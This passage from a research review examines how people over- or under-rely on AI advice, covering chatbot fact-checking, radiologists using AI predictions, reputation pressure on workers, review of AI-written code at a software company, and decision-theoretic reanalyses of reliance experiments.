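The pay gave participants little reason to check. A right answer earned 10p, on top of pay worth £12.50 an hour. At that rate, a minute of their time was worth about 21p, roughly twice that reward. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, so they probably excluded some of the people who checked least.

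Participants who checked the chatbot's answers with other AI tools were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web searches were not. The choice of questions may explain this. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results, so people who searched could easily find the same mistake again. The comparison is also correlational, because participants chose how to check, and those who used several AI tools may have differed in other ways.

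Half the participants used a friendly version of the chatbot, which added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. These participants agreed with wrong answers more often than those who used the neutral version.

Yazan and colleagues describe other experiments whose results are also mixed. In one, people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could consult other sources. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the chatbot still did worse than those without it. In another, people choosing the best of several options visited fewer websites with ChatGPT than with Google, and chose about equally well. Checking less can therefore save effort or let mistakes through, depending on how often the first answer is right.

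Researchers need to measure both checking and errors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who rely heavily on an AI and rarely verify its answers may be over-relying even when the usual measures look good, because this habit causes no errors while the AI is right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) records whether people follow a language model's links or search independently, as well as whether their answers are right. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that plants false information in a chatbot's replies, provides a search engine next to them, and measures how much of the false information ends up in people's finished work.

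An AI can also support a search without recommending an answer. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between two options by revealing facts about them one at a time. A chatbot summarised the participants' notes but did not suggest an answer, so they could not skip the search by accepting one. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose more accurately with the summaries, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would help. Participants tended to do less unnecessary searching when the summaries gave only the main point, while detailed summaries encouraged them to explore more.

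## Studies of professionals and workplaces

Most of the experiments so far used people hired online for tasks they had little or no experience with. Professionals know the work and often have information that the AI lacks. Concerns about their reputations and caseloads can also affect their reliance on an AI as strongly as a bonus does.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists use an AI's predictions. Two of the researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital, estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's predictions,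 the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to patients' histories.

The researchers used three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patient cases once, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. The last 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

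No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. By the specialists' standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

The first two rows of the table give the average gap between the radiologist's estimated probability and another verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

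| | X-ray only | Change with the AI's predictions | Change with clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the specialists' verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Gap from the AI's prediction | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but became no more accurate on average. The 95% range for the AI's effect on their errors runs from a 2% reduction to a 5% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely. They also worked about 4% more slowly, at a pace of 22.5 patients an hour with the AI's predictions compared with 23.3 without them.

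The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

These results depend partly on who decides the right answer. When the researchers replaced the specialists' verdict with the consensus of the other participants, who had the clinical history but no AI, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. Across the standards they tried, the average effect of the AI's predictions ranged from a 3% reduction in error to a 9% increase.

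A bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the radiologists' accuracy or reading time, though the experiment could have missed a change of up to about 10% in the size of errors. The radiologists earned a fixed amount per patient, which rewards speed, and some could also win $120 for accuracy. For a radiologist who read 60 patients, the bonus was worth at most $2 per patient, while the researchers paid the radiologists' companies between $7.50 and $13 per patient.

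### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

The radiologists did not simply ignore the AI or obey it. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how they combined its prediction with their own view. The best-fitting one was

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI).

The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the condition's usual frequency. If the AI and the radiologist had independent evidence, the evidence from each should get a weight of 1. By this standard, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

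Their second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow makes a radiologist 40% sure that this patient has it. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 40%. It adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as a second piece of evidence will become more certain, because 40% is well above the usual 15%. In the fitted model, the radiologist's estimate rises to 50%.

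The first mistake alone would only waste some of the AI's value, but the second can make a radiologist do worse with the AI's prediction than without it, as happened when the AI was unsure.

The AI's predictions may also have been too high. Their published average was about 31%, but the specialists found the two main conditions in only about 15% of cases. If that average covers the same two conditions, as it appears to, radiologists who accepted the AI's figures without adjusting them would have raised their estimates too often. Agarwal and colleagues do not settle whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the predictions meant.

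### Assigning each case to the AI or to a radiologist

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that either the AI or a radiologist should decide most cases alone. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and better still if they did not see its prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction saved no time in either situation.

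The researchers used the results for cloudy areas in the lungs to calculate the best division of work between radiologists and the AI. They valued a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of missing a condition. If a missed condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At a high enough cost, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

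For 100 patients, that last arrangement would take radiologists about 2 hours 23 minutes, compared with 4 hours 40 minutes if they read every X-ray, and would bring decisions closer to the specialists' verdicts. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement also left confident predictions to the AI, but showing people the uncertain ones made almost no difference.

The calculation probably overstates the time an ordinary hospital would save, because it considers one condition at a time. A radiologist who has to check an X-ray for a broken rib must still open it, even if the AI has ruled out cloudy areas in the lungs. Also, nobody in the experiment worked under the proposed arrangement, and radiologists who knew they received only the AI's uncertain cases might read them differently.

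### When other people can see who follows the AI

Colleagues and managers can often see how frequently a worker follows an AI's advice. If they think less of workers who follow it a lot, those workers have a reason to reject good advice. David Almog tested this in two experiments with the same task. Participants chose one of 16 categories for each of 50 blurred images, then saw the AI's answer. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

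For the first study, *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork for $10 each. A human resources (HR) specialist would score their work, and 30% of the freelancers would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted task again.

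The second experiment removed the career stakes. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, recruited 220 people who could win $5 if a randomly chosen answer was right. Afterwards, everyone had a short video call with the researcher to learn whether they had won. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

In the table, each pair gives the result when reliance was private and then when someone else would see it.

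| | HR specialist | Video call |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% → 26.2% | 44.0% → 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% → 56.0% | 78.7% → 71.8% |
| First answer right | 55.3% → 56.1% | 46.8% → 47.3% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% → 76.4% | 80.9% → 78.2% |

Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points in both experiments, though from different starting points. Effort cannot explain why participants relied less on the AI, because they had already worked out their own answers and could switch easily.

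When the specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, the freelancers rejected more of its advice but did not get better at choosing which advice to reject. They switched to the AI's answer on 4.3 fewer images in every 100 and got 2.7 fewer right, or 0.63 fewer for each switch they didn't make. Rejecting the extra advice at random would have had about the same effect. The AI was right on 85% of the images and the freelancers' first answers on about 56%, a gap of 29 points. The two disagreed on 47% of images, so switching in a randomly chosen disagreement would add an average of 29/47, or 0.62, right answers. Almog reached the same conclusion with a simulation.

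Most of the advice they rejected must therefore have been right, so they relied on the AI too little. They also spent about two more seconds on each first answer, though that difference could be due to chance. Taking the average times at face value, workers gave about 1.65 right answers a minute when the specialist could see their reliance and 1.82 when it was private.

### Reputation as a reward

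Reputation can enter the accept-or-solve choice in the same way as money. Almog's model is the threshold rule with no effort cost. If an evaluator penalises reliance, the worker switches only when

chance that own answer is right ≤ AI's accuracy − λ,

where λ is now the penalty for relying on the AI, measured in accuracy.

Almog estimated the penalty for relying on AI by asking rehired workers to score other workers' records. The scorers could earn more by giving high scores to people who would be accurate in the second job. Even so, each extra percentage point of reliance lowered a score by 0.36 points, while each extra point of accuracy raised it by about one. A worker who expected that penalty would switch to the answer of an AI with 85% accuracy only when less than 49% sure of their own. A worker who was between 49% and 85% sure would keep an answer they knew was less likely to be right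 than the AI's, in order to get a higher score.

The workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. When they could choose a compliment for their public profile, 12% of those whose reliance on AI was private chose one about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 26% of those whose reliance was not private. However, Almog had warned the second group that heavy use of AI might worry future employers, which may have influenced their choice.

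This fear was hard to remove. Workers who knew that the HR specialist had heard about their strong record on Upwork relied on the AI no more than those without this reassurance. In the video-call experiment, people relied less on the AI even though the researcher's opinion could not affect their pay or career. This drop came mainly from non-white participants, but the larger experiment found no difference by ethnicity, so the pattern may be due to chance.

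An employer who monitors reliance on AI to catch over-reliance could therefore cause under-reliance. A bonus for answering without the AI would add to the pressure to rely on it less. That pressure could improve decisions if workers were more accurate than the AI. In this study, no worker was as accurate alone as the AI. With its help, 18.5% of workers were more accurate than the AI alone when their reliance was visible, compared with 24.7% when it was private.

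### An order to double output

Companies can also reward output directly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted, normally after colleagues review them. When an AI has written the code, the reviewer must choose between approving it quickly and checking it.

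The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

The announcement had little immediate effect on output, which rose as developers used AI more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

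Pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The next table converts the published percentages into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
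| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures do not measure over-reliance. Some of the change came from company policy, because managers began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. But the target gave developers a reason to write code and no direct reward for reviewing a colleague's code carefully.

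Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less closely than other code. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance or rejection. The decline in human review therefore seems to result more from the growing workload than from special trust in AI's code.

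### What reverts reveal about review

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. If lighter review had let through many more serious mistakes, reverts should have become a larger share of all pull requests. Their share fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times while pull requests as a whole rose faster.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It says much less about whether reviewers were doing their job, because a mistake leads to a revert only if

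- a developer or an AI makes it;
- the review misses it;
- someone notices it later;
- they undo the change instead of repairing it.

The revert rate can stay the same even when review becomes much worse. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes once contained a serious mistake and reviewers missed a quarter of them, so 10 got through. If AI cuts the number of mistakes to 20 but hurried reviewers miss half of those, 10 still get through.

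Later repairs could also hide a decline. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were in old code or in new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This test is coarse because the researchers could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may take much longer to cause trouble.

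Researchers could test review better by planting known mistakes or having experts recheck a random sample of approved changes. The company's records cover more than two years of real work under a real target, but they lack the known right answers of the online experiments and data from a similar company without a target.

### Review of AI-written code at other organisations

Review has also declined at some other organisations, but not all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI software projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed over time. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small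 number of prolific people may account for it.

The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Only about half of their pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before the current AI tools were in use, so the low rate partly reflects an existing habit of lighter review.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 158 of 225 respondents found AI-written pull requests harder to approve than human-written ones. They said that the code often looks right when it is not, and that they cannot ask an author what it was meant to do. The AI's own tests and explanations did not always help, because reviewers felt they had to check those too. AI can increase both the number of changes to review and the effort each one takes, which makes it more tempting to approve changes without checking them properly.

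## Reviews and reanalyses of the experiments

Some researchers have pooled the results of hundreds of experiments, while others have compared participants with an ideal decision-maker. The pooled results show that people usually do better with AI than without it. On average, though, people with AI do worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Comparing people and AI together with the better of the two

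The largest pooled analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find papers, decide which to include and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the agents add new papers as they appear.

The researchers express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, which would put the typical person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

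An earlier analysis by the same researchers gave similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

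The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone. The automated one may contain errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from a different developer agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and found no wrong figures in another 30 papers. The sizes of the effects are less certain. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, so 0.53 may be too high, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20.

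The pooled figures also combine different kinds of performance. The 2026 analysis counts both finishing sooner and making fewer mistakes as improvements, so readers cannot tell from an average gain whether people became more accurate, worked faster, or traded some of one for the other.

The 2024 analysis found large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Kind of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
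|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

One of the pooled studies shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The study used the same interface for several tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

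Another likely reason is that a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Someone who ignores the AI completely does worse than the better of the two only when the AI is better. As AI systems improve, such shortfalls will become more common unless people overrule the AI less often.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both results come from comparing different experiments, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. The larger gains may simply have come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was better than they were.

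In the 2026 analysis, people and AI also did better together when they handled separate parts of the work. This fits the fact-checking experiment in which the AI decided the clear cases alone.

Results in medicine are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians. But clinicians with AI outperformed both unaided clinicians and the AI alone less often than expected.

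### Why over-reliance rates are hard to compare

Vaccaro and colleagues name differences in pay as one source of noise in their data. Of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 47 combined base pay with a bonus, 36 mentioned only base pay, 5 mentioned only a bonus and 8 did not mention payment. (The paper gives 41 for base pay alone, which seems to include the 5 with only a bonus.) Only five studies included a discussion of how the researchers had explained the payment to participants.

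An invented example shows how much pay can matter. A person is right 85% of the time without the AI, and working out an answer takes effort they value at 2p. The AI is right 75% of the time, and each case has two possible answers.

| Reward for a right answer | Value of accepting | Value of solving, after effort | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5p | 3.75p | 2.25p | 100% |
| 50p | 37.5p | 40.5p | 15% |

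The person does best to accept everything at 5p and to solve every case at 50p, where they agree with wrong advice only when they make the same mistake themselves. The 15% assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If one study paid 5p and another paid 50p and added explanations, a reader who compared how often people agreed with wrong advice in each could wrongly credit the explanations with the whole difference.

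Comparisons within an experiment are safer, because researchers can randomly assign participants to groups and pay them all in the same way. The size of an effect may still depend on the pay, which could be one reason results vary so much. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies, a change such as adding explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The studies also differed in how they measured reliance.

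Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers design payment in five steps:

1. Decide what behaviour the payment should encourage.
2. Set a fair base pay.
3. Design a bonus, if one would help.
4. Ask participants whether the payment seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the payment may have affected the results.

They also provide a template for reporting these choices and a public database of payment schemes. To show how the steps work, they applied them to a published trip-planning study that paid 20p for each right answer. They considered a larger bonus for being right when the AI was wrong, but rejected it because it would encourage the behaviour the study was designed to measure.

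The steps would make differences in pay easier to see but would not remove them. Researchers would still choose the amounts, so two studies could follow the advice and still report rates that readers cannot compare.

### What participants need to know

Whether accepting advice is a mistake also depends on what participants know about the AI and the task. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021 to see whether participants had enough information to work out the best response. This test applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

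Participants who know only an AI's overall accuracy may not be able to tell whether to believe a particular recommendation. Suppose an AI predicts whether flights will be delayed, and is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its warnings of a delay are right 80% of the time. If only 10 in every 100 are delayed, it correctly flags 8 of those but also flags 18 punctual flights, so its warnings are right only 31% of the time.

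Hullman and colleagues accept that a study like this can show how an explanation changes people's decisions, for example by leading them to follow more wrong advice. But such a study cannot show that people decided badly given what they knew.

They also found that only 7 of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. At least 14 paid a flat amount, which gave participants no financial reason to be accurate.

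### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers a way to measure how much people lose by relying on an AI badly. It treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. An ideal decision-maker has the same information and payoffs as the person, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff.

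The researchers divide the gap between this ideal and a real participant into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, each with two possible answers. In the 60 routine cases, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 20%. In the 40 unusual cases, the AI is right 30% of the time and the person 70%. Every right answer earns the same amount.

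| | Follows the AI, routine cases | Follows the AI, unusual cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Ideal, but must follow the AI 70 times | 60 | 10 | 72 |
| Participant | 50 | 20 | 62 |

The participant over-relies on the AI, following it 70 times while the ideal decision-maker follows it 60 times. But over-reliance accounts for only 4 of the 14 correct answers they lose (76 − 72). The other 10 (72 − 62) are discrimination loss.

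The researchers express both losses as a share of the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and always keeping the first answer gives 40. Choosing case by case could give at most 16 more right answers than always following the AI. Reliance loss is therefore 4/16, or 25%, and discrimination loss is 10/16, or about 63%.

A warning to trust the AI less could make this participant's decisions worse. If they followed the AI only 60 times, the ideal level of reliance, but were no better at choosing when to follow it, they would get about 59 cases right instead of 62.

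Even the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on 12 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, because the AI's answer is the better choice on routine cases.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had trouble choosing when to follow an AI. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice (rates calculated from the published shares of all trials). The four versions of the display changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. In the best version, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they could have reached by accepting all the advice.

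### Three experiments reanalysed

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies the method to the law school questions in the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this over-reliance caused very little loss. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

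The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because, when nearly every case is unique, the main method effectively gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer. No person could meet that standard, so the researchers repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases. Discrimination loss was still much the larger of the two losses.

They also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their results in every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from having people's answers as well as the AI's. Participants lost more by rejecting correct advice than by following any wrong advice they may have accepted.

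In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's advice first and people who answered before seeing it. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI without helping them choose which cases to rely on it for.

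### How much of the AI's information people use

Some of the same researchers later extended the method to measure how much useful information a set of decisions contains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own decisions about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, which means much of the information in the AI's predictions was lost.

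Guo and colleagues also tested whether a different explanation would help. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI. One AI used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so participants could not interpret them. An ordinary explanation, which showed how each fact affected the AI's estimate, cut people's average error by 5.9 percentage points, about the same as with no explanation. When the display also highlighted the facts that added most to what people already knew, error fell by 6.9 points. The researchers designed the task so that the AI could use information that people could not, and the benefit may be smaller where the AI has less of this advantage.

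### Over-reliance and what participants could earn

The reanalyses of all three experiments score only accuracy, not the time people spent. They also assume that people work out their own answer before considering the advice, so they leave out the effort that accepting advice can save. Counting that effort changes some conclusions about over-reliance.

The maze experiments are the clearest case of participants having little financial reason to check the AI's suggestions. Pay was flat in the first three studies, so participants lost no money by accepting every suggestion. If a participant's time was worth $12 an hour, the rate in those studies, the 1-cent bonus in the fourth justified less than one extra second of work per maze, and the 50-cent bonus justified about 38 seconds. Accepting a wrong suggestion was therefore a sensible response to the lower bonus. It was also sensible for most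 participants in the alien experiments, who earned a flat amount and had little chance of winning the prize.

Almog's video-call experiment found under-reliance, and this conclusion is better supported. Participants knew how accurate the AI was and had already given their own answers, so switching took almost no effort. When the researcher would see how much they relied on the AI, they were less accurate, which cut their expected winnings from the $5 prize by about 14 cents. They may have thought making a better impression was worth that much, but it was a loss under the rule that set their pay.

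In the film experiments with stakes, people who could ask the AI also lost money on average, though they could have declined to answer. They clearly relied on the AI too much for their own good, but they didn't necessarily reason badly. If they had no reason to suspect that the AI was almost always wrong, they could sensibly have expected to gain by following it.
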